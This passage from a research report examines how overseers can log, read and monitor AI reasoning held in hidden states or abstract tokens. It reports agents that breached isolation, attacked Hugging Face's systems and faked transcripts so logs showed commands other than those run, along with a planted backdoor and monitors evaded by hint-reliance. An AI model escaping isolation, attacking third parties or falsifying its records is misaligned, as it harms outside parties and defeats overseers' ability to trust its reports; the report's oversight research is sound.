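For a chain of six thoughts, recomputing the vectors will probably come close enough to the originals. For long chains, an overseer may have to store the vectors. The overseer can then use them like stored tokens, feeding them all in and recomputing the other hidden states in one pass. The overseer can also use them to check the log, because the model should produce something very close to the recorded eleventh vector when given the first ten.

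| Kind of reasoning | What to store besides the prompt and weights | Size for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | the tokens | 21.5 kilobytes |
| Abstract tokens, 64 symbols | the tokens | 7.5 kilobytes |
| Pause tokens | how many there were | a few bytes |
| Looped layers, with text | the tokens and the number of loops | about 21.5 kilobytes |
| Continuous thoughts | nothing in principle, the vectors for long chains | up to 82 megabytes |
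| Full-bandwidth transformer | the tokens, and probably the vector beside each one | up to 82 megabytes |

The full-bandwidth transformer is the easiest to log badly, because the stored words don't correct the hidden states passed along with them. Differences between the original hidden states and those recomputed from the log could therefore grow throughout the reasoning, even if the log contains every word.

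Developers could also reduce the rounding differences at their source by computing with 32-bit numbers, but this takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues built a version that uses less memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32, and fewer than 3.4% of its responses diverged. Another option is software that adds numbers in the same order however busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues note that this gives identical results only if the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same. An auditor who opens the log years later may not have the same type of chip.

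### What an unreadable log still allows

Exact search is the main advantage of discrete tokens. Suppose an overseer catches a model sabotaging a task and finds the token sequence C AE F in its abstract trace. A text search will find every other run that contains it.

Many of the matches will be accidental. If a model chose among 64 tokens at random, a given sequence of three would turn up in about one in 2,000 full traces, or nearly 500 times in a million logs. Real traces would give even more accidental matches for sequences of common tokens, because token frequencies roughly follow a power law. Longer sequences make better search terms, but any match only identifies a trace to examine further.

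Overseers can also ask the model the same question a hundred times and see which parts of the trace stay the same, or compare traces from before and after an update. A sudden change in the traces' length or tokens would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody knew what the tokens meant.

Logs of continuous thoughts allow looser searches than logs of tokens do. A computer can find the stored vectors nearest to a given one, but someone has to decide how near a vector must be to count as a match.

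Someone may also learn to read a log years after the run. If researchers worked out what AE does in one model, every stored trace from that model would become more informative. Later versions of the model might use AE differently, which is another reason to record the version.

### What the Hugging Face logs revealed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much investigators can learn from readable logs. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with Greenblatt over six days at OpenAI, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

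The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them left messages in a shared software store by writing the text as folder names. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Much of the investigation didn't depend on the agents' reasoning. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching their text for the message board's address. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact commands that sent them. They also found 5,855 files that the agents had cut into pieces and encoded as strings that look like gibberish. They decoded 4,489 of these files, which was far easier than deciphering abstract tokens would be because the encodings were standard. All of this work would still have been possible if the agents had reasoned in opaque tokens or hidden states, because their commands and messages would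 still have been text.

Without the chains of thought, the agents' motives would have been harder to establish. The chains of thought suggest that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the software that scored the test worked. An investigator who saw only the agents breaking into private datasets might conclude that they wanted the test answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, though METR didn't check these classifications in detail. The agents also discussed the scorer in their messages, so the chains of thought weren't the only evidence.

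The logged reasoning was close to the only evidence of what the agents knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Without such passages, it would be hard to tell an agent that misunderstood its instructions from one that understood them and went ahead anyway. A developer would need to fix these two problems differently.

Thoughts that lead to no action are an even clearer case. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None did, so a record of only commands and messages would not show that they had considered it.

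The reasoning also helped when the record of actions was false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts contain such fakes. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's next thoughts show that this was a successful test. METR found only small, obvious fakes but couldn't rule out better ones.

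The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their chains of thought. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on them. Other agents may behave differently, so an overseer should store any log where agents can't alter it.

Even readable logs were hard to review. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. But it could at least read the transcripts because they were in a language it knew, an advantage it would not have had with abstract tokens.

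Replay couldn't have filled the gap, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR could not run it, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. The English log was still useful because investigators could read it without the model. If the model had reasoned in abstract tokens, they would have had the symbols but no way to recover the hidden states. With pause tokens, they would have had only a count of the tokens.

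### Memories and messages in hidden states

The logs discussed so far each cover a single run that starts from a readable prompt. A model might also save hidden states from one conversation and use them as input to a later one. Sheffield and colleagues call this an opaque memory. They find it less worrying than continuous thoughts because the loop is slower, and they discuss a looser definition of opaque serial depth that would ignore loops that take a day or a week. This definition might be a reasonable measure of fast hidden planning, but it doesn't help someone trying to reconstruct events.

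To replay a run that used an opaque memory, an overseer needs an exact copy of the memory as it was when the run read it. To find out where the memory's contents came from, the overseer also needs a record of the run that wrote it, and perhaps an earlier memory which that run had read. If the system overwrote that earlier memory without saving a copy, the overseer can't trace the contents any further back. Text memories need copies too, but a person can read a saved one without reconstructing its history.

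Agents could pass hidden states to each other in the same way. Redwood Research wants companies to say whether agents receive parts of each other's cache of earlier hidden states. Its proposal reports no experiments with such systems, so its concern is based on how they would work.

In a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a full-width shared cache takes up about half a megabyte per token, so 1,000 tokens need about 500 megabytes, compared with about two kilobytes as text. If the sender was a standard transformer, the overseer can recompute the cache from the sender's token log, and needs to add only a short note of which agent sent which stretch, to whom and when. If the sender used continuous thoughts, or received hidden states from other agents, the overseer might have to store the cache itself.

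Such notes would at least show who contacted whom. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator could have seen from them that one agent was messaging hundreds of others. But METR learned from the text that many of these messages were assignments, and that the agents pressed some recipients to sacrifice their runs for the group. One message told an agent to go ahead only "if you accept permadeath". A cache might convey the same request, but an overseer's log would show only the size and time of the transfer.

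## Probing hidden states and translating them into words

A model's hidden states are long lists of numbers, so an overseer who has stored or recomputed them still needs a way to interpret them. Researchers have built several tools for this, ranging from simple ones that produce a yes-or-no answer to one question about a vector to ones that generate several paragraphs about it. Tools that generate free text can give an overseer more information, but they can also fabricate more.

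### Probes and lenses

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To detect 1200 in John's problem, a researcher would collect hidden states from many problems, label those from problems whose solution has 1200 as an intermediate result, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe takes almost no compute to run, so an overseer could apply it to every hidden state a model computes.

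But a probe tests only for the property someone chose to look for, and it can learn to detect something else instead. If most of the 1200 problems in the training set were about books, the probe might detect books, and it would look accurate until someone tried it on a problem about fuel.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. A model normally turns only its final hidden state into probabilities for words. The lens applies the same step to any hidden state:

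$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

Norm rescales the vector, the model's own matrix $W_U$ scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method suits continuous thoughts because they come from the last layer, and $W_U$ is normally applied to that layer's output.

However, the lens returns a ranked list of tokens for any vector, even one that encodes nothing a word could express. It also shows only single tokens, so a long number may appear in part or not at all. Hidden states from lower layers may be in a format that $W_U$ can't decode. A tuned lens addresses this last problem by training a small translator for each layer. *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, a LessWrong post, reports that on CODI, translators trained on ordinary text worked better than translators trained on the continuous thoughts. This suggests that CODI's thoughts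 stay close to the vectors the model uses for text.

Trained decoders can write out a whole reasoning step. An overseer could keep using the decoder from SIM-CoT's training. But like Token Assorted's decoder, it might write a correct equation for a thought that encodes a mistake.

### Language models that describe hidden states

An activation oracle is a language model that takes hidden states as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by training copies of the models they wanted to study. The prompt contains placeholder symbols and a question, such as whether a text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the vector under study, $v$, to the oracle's own hidden state $h$ at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

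$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a model's instructions or the properties of a text, and others required the oracle to give the words just before or after the ones that produced the vectors. Training took only ten hours on one graphics processor for an eight-billion-parameter model.

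One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. The oracle often answers even when it has little evidence, because nobody trained it to express doubt.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from a hidden state and answer from that text alone. If it recovered John's question from a continuous thought, it could multiply 3 by 400 itself and report 1200, regardless of what the model had computed.

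To test whether oracles do more than this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions about these people correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. These oracles were therefore reading something beyond the text, though not very reliably.

Training an oracle for continuous thoughts is difficult because someone has to supply questions with known answers. A blogger at iter.ca tried it with CODI and found that choosing the training tasks was the hardest part.

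Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of a hidden state. The other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone, and reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that make this easier. The measure of success is

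$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector, $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many examples. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this. Because the calculation appeared nowhere in the text, finding it meant reading the hidden states, and opaque reasoning would require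 the same.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of a passage about Korean history named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could only establish this for claims about the text, because they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

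The first stage of training adds another risk. The verbaliser learns from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers asked to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at a given point in a text. The verbaliser therefore starts out writing what another model generated as plausible, and later training corrects this only where doing so helps to rebuild the vector.

| Tool | What it needs besides the hidden states | What it returns | How it can mislead |
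|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | labelled examples | one probability | detects something that merely accompanies the label |
| Logit lens | the model's weights | a ranked list of tokens | returns words for any vector |
| Trained decoder | vectors paired with text | the text of a step | fills gaps with typical text |
| Activation oracle | questions with known answers | an answer | guesses, or works the answer out from recovered text |
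| Natural language autoencoder | starting summaries and a lot of computation | several short paragraphs | invents details |

An autoencoder uses about 500 tokens to describe each hidden state, so describing every state in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Describing six continuous thoughts would take only about 3,000 tokens. But autoencoders and oracles both start as copies of the model whose states they describe, so copies of a model as small as GPT-2 would probably describe its states badly.

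### Whether the thoughts are needed at all

If a model could have answered without a continuous thought, reading that thought does little to explain how the model reached its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore stopped Coconut and CODI after zero to five of their usual six thoughts and checked whether the answers changed. On two sets of logic problems, the answers almost never changed, even with no thoughts. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps on the same problems. On the school math problems, the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI typically settled on their answers after half to two-thirds of their thoughts.

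The thoughts may matter less in math than this suggests, because a model that has always had six thoughts before answering might do badly when it gets fewer. Training one model to answer in several ways allows a fairer comparison. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, using CODI and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. On GSM8k, the model scored 36.7% when it answered directly, 41.6% with continuous thoughts and 42.1% with written reasoning. The thoughts raised its score from 67.8% to 83.3% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, but made no difference on common-sense questions.

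Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the same approach to both methods and two base models. On the school math problems, the effect of continuous thoughts ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.9. The loss came from CODI with Llama, which had gained 4.9 points in the other study. The benefit on these problems is evidently small and depends on details of training.

### Numbers inside continuous thoughts

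Cywinski and colleagues looked inside the same CODI model as it solved problems with a fixed pattern. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The solution runs 3+5=8, 8×2=16, 8+16=24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third thought and 16 at the fifth. Across 1,000 problems of this type, the intermediate results had high probabilities at these positions even when the final answer was wrong. Most other tokens the lens returned were hard to interpret. Swapping vectors between problems gave evidence that the model uses the stored numbers.

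The researchers knew where to look because the pattern was fixed. For more varied problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the search. Their program lists the ten most probable tokens at each thought, then works backward from the final answer, checking whether the numbers needed for each step appear at earlier positions. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the program found a complete known solution in 65% of correctly answered problems, and in 93% when it could also take numbers from the question.

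For the other three models, the program found a solution in 65% to 71% of cases when the search could use the question's numbers, but in only 8% to 17% when it couldn't. These models seem to store the results of calculations but not the numbers that went into them. As a check, the program also looked for solutions to five unrelated problems each time, and found a solution to at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases. This suggests the lists weren't so long that they would contain a solution to any problem.

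The success rate fell as solutions got longer. In an earlier version of the study, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found solutions in 99% of correctly answered two-step problems for Coconut, but in only 38% of five-step problems. For CODI, the rate fell from 85% to 20%. The five-step figures cover just 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI, and some of the failures came from the search itself. In one problem, Coconut seems to have added 36, 40 and 46 in a single step, whereas the known solution added two of them first.

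This search can't explain many wrong answers, because it only looks for correct solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a method that doesn't need a correct solution. It takes the most probable number at each thought, lists calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. On John's problem, changing 400 pages to 500 should turn a stored 1200 into 1500. The method runs three such tests on each proposed step.

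In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, every step passed at least one test in 93% of correctly answered problems, and all three in 67%. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower when the answer was wrong. The method therefore reveals least about the cases an overseer would most want to understand, though the absence of a verified solution could be a warning. The researchers had to limit this experiment to 460 problems whose numbers the lens could display. They stress that their evidence is correlational, so even a verified solution may not be the one the model used.

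Longer chains of dependent steps may be a harder test. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) gave CODI calculations in which each result feeds into the next. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, CODI stored the intermediate results when there were fewer than three steps, but in longer problems the middle results were missing. Liang and Pan used linear probes as well as the logit lens, so a failure of the lens alone can't explain the missing results. The model may have found a shortcut.

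All of these models learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts contain familiar numbers. Cywinski and colleagues expect that a model trained by reinforcement learning alone could develop stranger representations. Some evidence already suggests that training matters. In work by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, cited by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, models trained from scratch to use continuous thoughts searched several paths in parallel on logic problems, while models that had first learned ordinary text did not.

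### One hidden state, two readings

The looped model Huginn shows how much a reading of a hidden state can depend on the tool. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used two tools, the logit lens and the coda lens, to examine the four blocks of layers that Huginn repeats, on simple problems such as (9+8)×2. The coda lens first passes a hidden state through the layers that Huginn normally runs after its last loop.

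After the fourth block, the logit lens returned "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 for the same hidden state. After the first block, the logit lens returned mostly numbers and the coda lens returned words like "answer" and "clarification". An overseer who used only one lens could easily conclude that the model does arithmetic in some blocks and something else in others.

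The fourth block's output may look different because it goes either into the next loop or into the final layers that produce a word. The coda lens works well there because those layers were trained to decode that output, but they weren't trained to decode the first block's.

The study also looked for step-by-step reasoning. For 2×3+1, a model that worked in steps should favour 6 in an early loop and 7 in a later one. In 67 problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer already ahead. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result briefly overtook the final answer in most cases, and nobody has explained why.

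This is weak evidence about looped models in general. Huginn answered only 19% of these problems correctly without written reasoning, so there may have been little reasoning to find. The researchers also acknowledge that their tools could have missed reasoning spread across many parts of the hidden states.

### A continuous channel built from words

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind with 26 billion parameters. They asked whether people can read what the model passes between rounds of revision. DiffusionGemma fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens, then revises the whole canvas in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on a draft and a vector for every position.

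If none of it counts as readable, the upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the figure for the matching Gemma 4 model. If all of it counts as readable, the bound falls to 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times the Gemma figure. The higher bound assumes the model runs all 48 rounds, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that bound by about two-thirds.

DiffusionGemma's vectors are easier to read than Coconut's because each one is a blend of token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities as in soft thinking. The probabilities are therefore a complete list of what went into the vector. Coconut feeds back a raw hidden state that could point in any direction, so researchers using a lens can only estimate which words it resembles.

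A complete list of token probabilities is still very long, so Engels and colleagues tested how much of it the model needs. At every position, they kept the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens and spread the remainder evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, competition math and graduate-level science. It did equally well when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%.

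This shows that the model can do without the rest of the list on these tests, but not that people can understand what remains. Engels and colleagues therefore compared the remaining tokens with the final text in responses to 800 real user prompts. They counted a token as explained if it matched or resembled a word in the final text within ten positions of it.

More than 85% of the tokens were explained with the 3% cutoff, even in the first rounds. The top-eight rule left many more unexplained, especially in late rounds. By then the model gives nearly all the probability to one word, and the other seven are probably noise, though nobody can rule out that they carry information.

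The figure of 1.1 therefore depends on accepting these guesses as readable. Redwood's rule doesn't accept blends, so the higher figure would presumably stand under it. The cuts also preserved the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens. The difference between a probability of 0.52 and one of 0.48 could in principle carry information that a list of words leaves out.

The result also applies only to what passes between rounds. Engels and colleagues couldn't get the logit lens to work well on the layers within a round. They warn that a model with a different design, or one trained heavily with reinforcement learning to give correct answers, might be much harder to read.

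They also ran tests like the ones OpenAI ran on Astra, in which a second model answers questions about the reasoning. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. It wrote less reasoning on every test, which usually makes monitoring harder, so the comparison may understate how easy it is to monitor.

But the model's responses in these tests ran over many canvases, and it finishes each canvas before starting the next. Across canvases, it therefore works much like an ordinary model that writes one token after another. Reasoning that fits within a single canvas could be harder to monitor, and a future model with larger canvases could do more of its reasoning within one.

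### Readable drafts, unclear process

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means being able to read every draft, from algorithmic transparency, which means understanding how the model got from one draft to the next. Algorithmic transparency is harder to achieve.

DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth round, its answer was 9, which would be right if 400 counted. Over the next three rounds, it filled in the square roots further down the canvas and changed the answer to 8. The order suggests that the reasoning caused the correction, but the drafts alone don't prove it.

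In an ordinary chain of thought, a token can depend only on what came before it, which narrows the search for causes. In DiffusionGemma, every position can influence every other position in the next round. When the model writes code, it often settles on the main loop first and then fills in variables and comments that appear earlier in the program, so a reader who assumes it wrote from top to bottom will misunderstand how it produced the code.

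Some of the reasoning never reaches the final text. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". An overseer would need the drafts to see this. Saving and checking the probabilities for every round would take much more storage and computation.

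The drafts can also contain two versions of a sentence at once. Before the model settled on 9 in the square-number problem, it gave similar weight to a one-digit and a two-digit answer. The second digit shifted every later word by one place, so many positions contained a mixture of two different words. A reader would have to work out which words belonged together. Engels and colleagues saw this only with spacing, but two competing plans mixed in this way could be very hard to separate.

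Readings of continuous thoughts have the same limitation. Finding 8 at the third thought and 16 at the fifth doesn't show how CODI got from one to the other. In school math, the question leaves few possible routes, and tests that change the question can narrow them further. But a model planning a long project could get from one readable state to the next in many ways. An autoencoder wouldn't show which way the model took either, since each description covers a single hidden state.

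### The hidden states behind opaque tokens

All of these tools also work on opaque tokens, because an overseer can recompute the hidden states at those positions from a token log. This has already worked for filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate values in DeepSeek V3's hidden states at the dots used as filler.

Nobody seems to have published a translation of abstract reasoning tokens that were learned without a built-in link to text. Ramji and colleagues counted how often their tokens occurred, and Su and colleagues relied on the decoder that had helped create their codes. The ideas below are therefore untested.

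The logit lens might work well here because Ramji and colleagues use constrained decoding. The software discards all the ordinary tokens, which had 97% of the probability in the earlier example, but an overseer could record the most likely ones. If 1200 often appeared among them at the right point, the model would be producing a partly readable trace that nobody currently looks at. But training might have reduced these probabilities to almost nothing, in which case an overseer would do better to look at lower layers.

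The small vocabulary also makes it possible to compile a dictionary, which would need only 64 entries, whereas a continuous thought may never occur twice in exactly the same form. A researcher could collect the hidden states at thousands of occurrences of AE, read them with a lens or a probe, and see what they have in common. But the dictionary would be of little use if AE meant something different in every context, or if it only gave the model a position at which to compute.

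Probes could help to show whether abstract tokens carry a message or only give the model a place to compute. Researchers would train one classifier to recover an intermediate result from the tokens alone, and another to recover it from the hidden states at the same positions. If only the second succeeded, the result would be in the hidden states and not in the choice of tokens. The hidden states also contain information about the question, so the second classifier would have to do better than one trained on hidden states from the end of the question, before any abstract tokens.

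A decoder could learn to translate the abstract tokens from the warm-up data, which pairs them with English reasoning. But it might keep producing sensible English long after reinforcement learning had changed how the model reasons.

Activation oracles and autoencoders would need new training data. An oracle that learned to predict the surrounding tokens would also answer in abstract tokens, which a reader couldn't understand. An autoencoder's training starts with another model's summaries of text, and no model can summarise "C AE F A" without having learned what it means. A developer could instead use summaries of the English reasoning from the warm-up data, but the verbaliser might then learn to describe the reasoning that people expected. It would also use a lot of compute, since describing one layer's hidden states for a full trace of 128 tokens would take about 64,000 tokens.

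The published readings come almost entirely from continuous thoughts and filler, but this doesn't show that abstract tokens are harder to read. To compare them directly, researchers could train the same base model on the same math problems, once with continuous thoughts and once with abstract tokens, and then run Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search on the hidden states of both versions. They would need to adjust for the number of positions, because 128 lists of ten tokens are much more likely than six lists to contain the right numbers by chance.

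## Monitoring: detecting a behaviour in opaque reasoning

A monitor can sometimes detect a particular behaviour from hidden states that nobody has managed to put into words, because it only has to judge whether the behaviour took place, not translate the model's reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how much worse monitoring gets when reasoning moves from text into continuous thoughts.

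### Did the hint change the answer?

One study compared four versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. One version answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in continuous thoughts, one using CODI and the other SIM-CoT. Each question included a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and a monitor had to tell whether the model had relied on it.

To find out, the researchers ran each model with and without the hint. If $h$ is the hinted answer, $a_1$ the model's answer with the hint and $a_0$ its answer without it, then

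$$Y = 1 \ \text{ if } a_1 = h \text{ and } a_0 \neq h, \qquad Y = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The monitor sees only the run with the hint. Suppose the hint for John's problem is 60. A model that would have answered 60 without the hint didn't rely on it, but a model that would have answered 120 did. Both answer 60 with the hint, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on it.

The hint is always the correct answer. A wrong hint would make the test too easy. A model would rarely give that wrong answer without the hint, so a monitor could just check whether the answer matched the hint.

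The CODI and SIM-CoT models for math didn't show the behaviour at first. With the hint, CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions further on questions with hints and saved copies along the way. The saved copies relied on the hint to different degrees. The final CODI copies answered 94.5% of questions correctly with the hint and 54.4% without it.

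They tried four kinds of monitor:

- a simple rule that flags every answer that matches the hint
- a larger language model, Qwen3-14B, that reads the question, the hint and the written reasoning and follows a prompt
- a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which reads whatever text is available, including translations of the continuous thoughts by the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder
- a probe on the hidden states at the answer

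The metric is AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen case with the behaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

### Why written reasoning helps in arithmetic

On school math problems, when a model relies on the hint, its answer often contradicts its own calculations. One model calculated 20-4=16 and 16/20\*100=80, then answered 60. The last calculation disagreed with the answer in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others.

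Common-sense questions make it easier to justify a hinted answer. Contradictions between the reasoning and the answer were much rarer, though one model wrote that a comforter is usually found in a bedroom and then chose "living room". Usually the model found something plausible to say in favour of the hinted option. The reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of the hint-driven cases and 7% of the others.

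A rough calculation shows how much this matters. For a monitor that only answers yes or no,

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{share of cases caught} - \text{share of false alarms})$$

A monitor that flagged only mismatches would score about 0.88 on the math questions and 0.60 on the common-sense questions. The prompted model, instructed to look for reasoning that didn't support the answer, scored about 0.88 and 0.67. Mismatches could therefore account for nearly everything it found in math.

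Ferreira and colleagues also tested this directly by replacing the reasoning in the hint-driven common-sense cases with reasoning from another question, which forced a mismatch. The fine-tuned reader's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

### What the probe recovers

The table shows average scores for the fine-tuned readers and the probes. The first number in each cell is for questions from the dataset used to train the models, and the second is for questions from a new dataset of the same general type. The first numbers come from adding back the reported losses, so they could be off by about 0.01.

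| How the model reasons | What the monitor reads | Math: familiar, new | Common sense: familiar, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | question and answer | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.67 |
| Answers directly | hidden states | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | question, reasoning and answer | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | hidden states | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| CODI | question and answer | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.64 |
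| CODI | the same, with logit lens | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.77, 0.63 |
| CODI | hidden states | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | question and answer | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.79, 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | the same, with logit lens | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.77, 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | the same, with decoder | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | hidden states | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.53 |

On familiar math questions, the probe did about equally well however the model reasoned. With the logit lens, the readers of continuous thoughts also did almost as well as the reader of written reasoning. SIM-CoT's decoder hardly helped, even though SIM-CoT's training ties each thought to a written step. On the common-sense questions, the decoder's output had degenerated into stock phrases. When asked where the US keeps its strategic gold reserve, the model answered correctly, but the decoder produced sentences about people vacationing in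 a house.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is written or continuous. The math results support this, but the kind of reasoning seemed to matter on new common-sense questions. On those, the probe's score fell by 0.17 with CODI and 0.25 with SIM-CoT, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 for the other two versions. With SIM-CoT, its score was close to chance. The difference is hard to explain, because continuous thoughts contribute so little on questions like these.

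The version that answers directly has no reasoning to read, yet a monitor that saw only the question and the answer scored 0.87 in math. The hint is always correct, so a model that relies on it would otherwise have been wrong. A monitor can therefore score well by learning which questions are hard for the model, without detecting anything about how the model used the hint. The probe could be doing the same, which is another reason for caution.

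The probe's decisions also depended mostly on the hidden states at the answer itself. When Ferreira and colleagues limited the monitors to the reasoning, a probe did better than a text reader on continuous thoughts in math, while a text reader mostly did better on written reasoning. Scores were generally lower on the common-sense questions. An overseer who wants to stop an action before the model takes it would need a monitor that works from the reasoning alone.

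All of this comes from one small model and one behaviour that the researchers had to train into it.

### A plan that doesn't reach the answer

Relying on a correct hint is harmless. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) studied a behaviour closer to what overseers fear, where a model reasons towards harm and then gives an innocent answer. Ramjee trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to use Coconut-style continuous thoughts on 10,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning.

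The training also planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. This backdoor had two triggers. When the first was present, the model's reasoning was immoral, but its answer stayed moral unless the second was present too.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | moral | moral | 94.2% |
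| First only | immoral | moral | 91.7% |
| Second only | moral | moral | 93.8% |
| Both | immoral | immoral | 12.4% |

Nobody can read the model's thoughts, so this design tests its answers instead. If adding the second trigger makes the answer immoral, the model was in what Ramjee calls an armed state.

Ramjee trained a linear probe at each thought to separate runs with both triggers from runs with only the second. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could separate runs with only the first trigger from runs with none, where the answers look alike. The AUROC was 0.951 at the first thought and fell steadily to 0.651 at the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model plans early and then suppresses the plan, and that monitors should therefore concentrate on the early thoughts.

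A simpler explanation is that the probe may be picking up a trace of the first trigger in the hidden states, which could easily fade over six thoughts. Ramjee chose the pairs so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the second trigger, but in both pairs the first trigger appears on only one side. A third trigger that did nothing in training would help to settle this. If a probe could detect it just as well, the original probes may have been detecting words in the prompt rather than a harmful plan.

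Ramjee's result still shows that a continuous thought can contain a warning sign that the answer lacks, but it doesn't yet show that a probe would find a plan that developed without a trigger.

### Hints that written reasoning leaves out

Models that reason in text also leave things out, and probes can recover some of it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models with four to eight billion parameters multiple-choice questions with hints. Each hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt. They kept only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, then tried to distinguish answers the hint had changed from answers the model would have given anyway.

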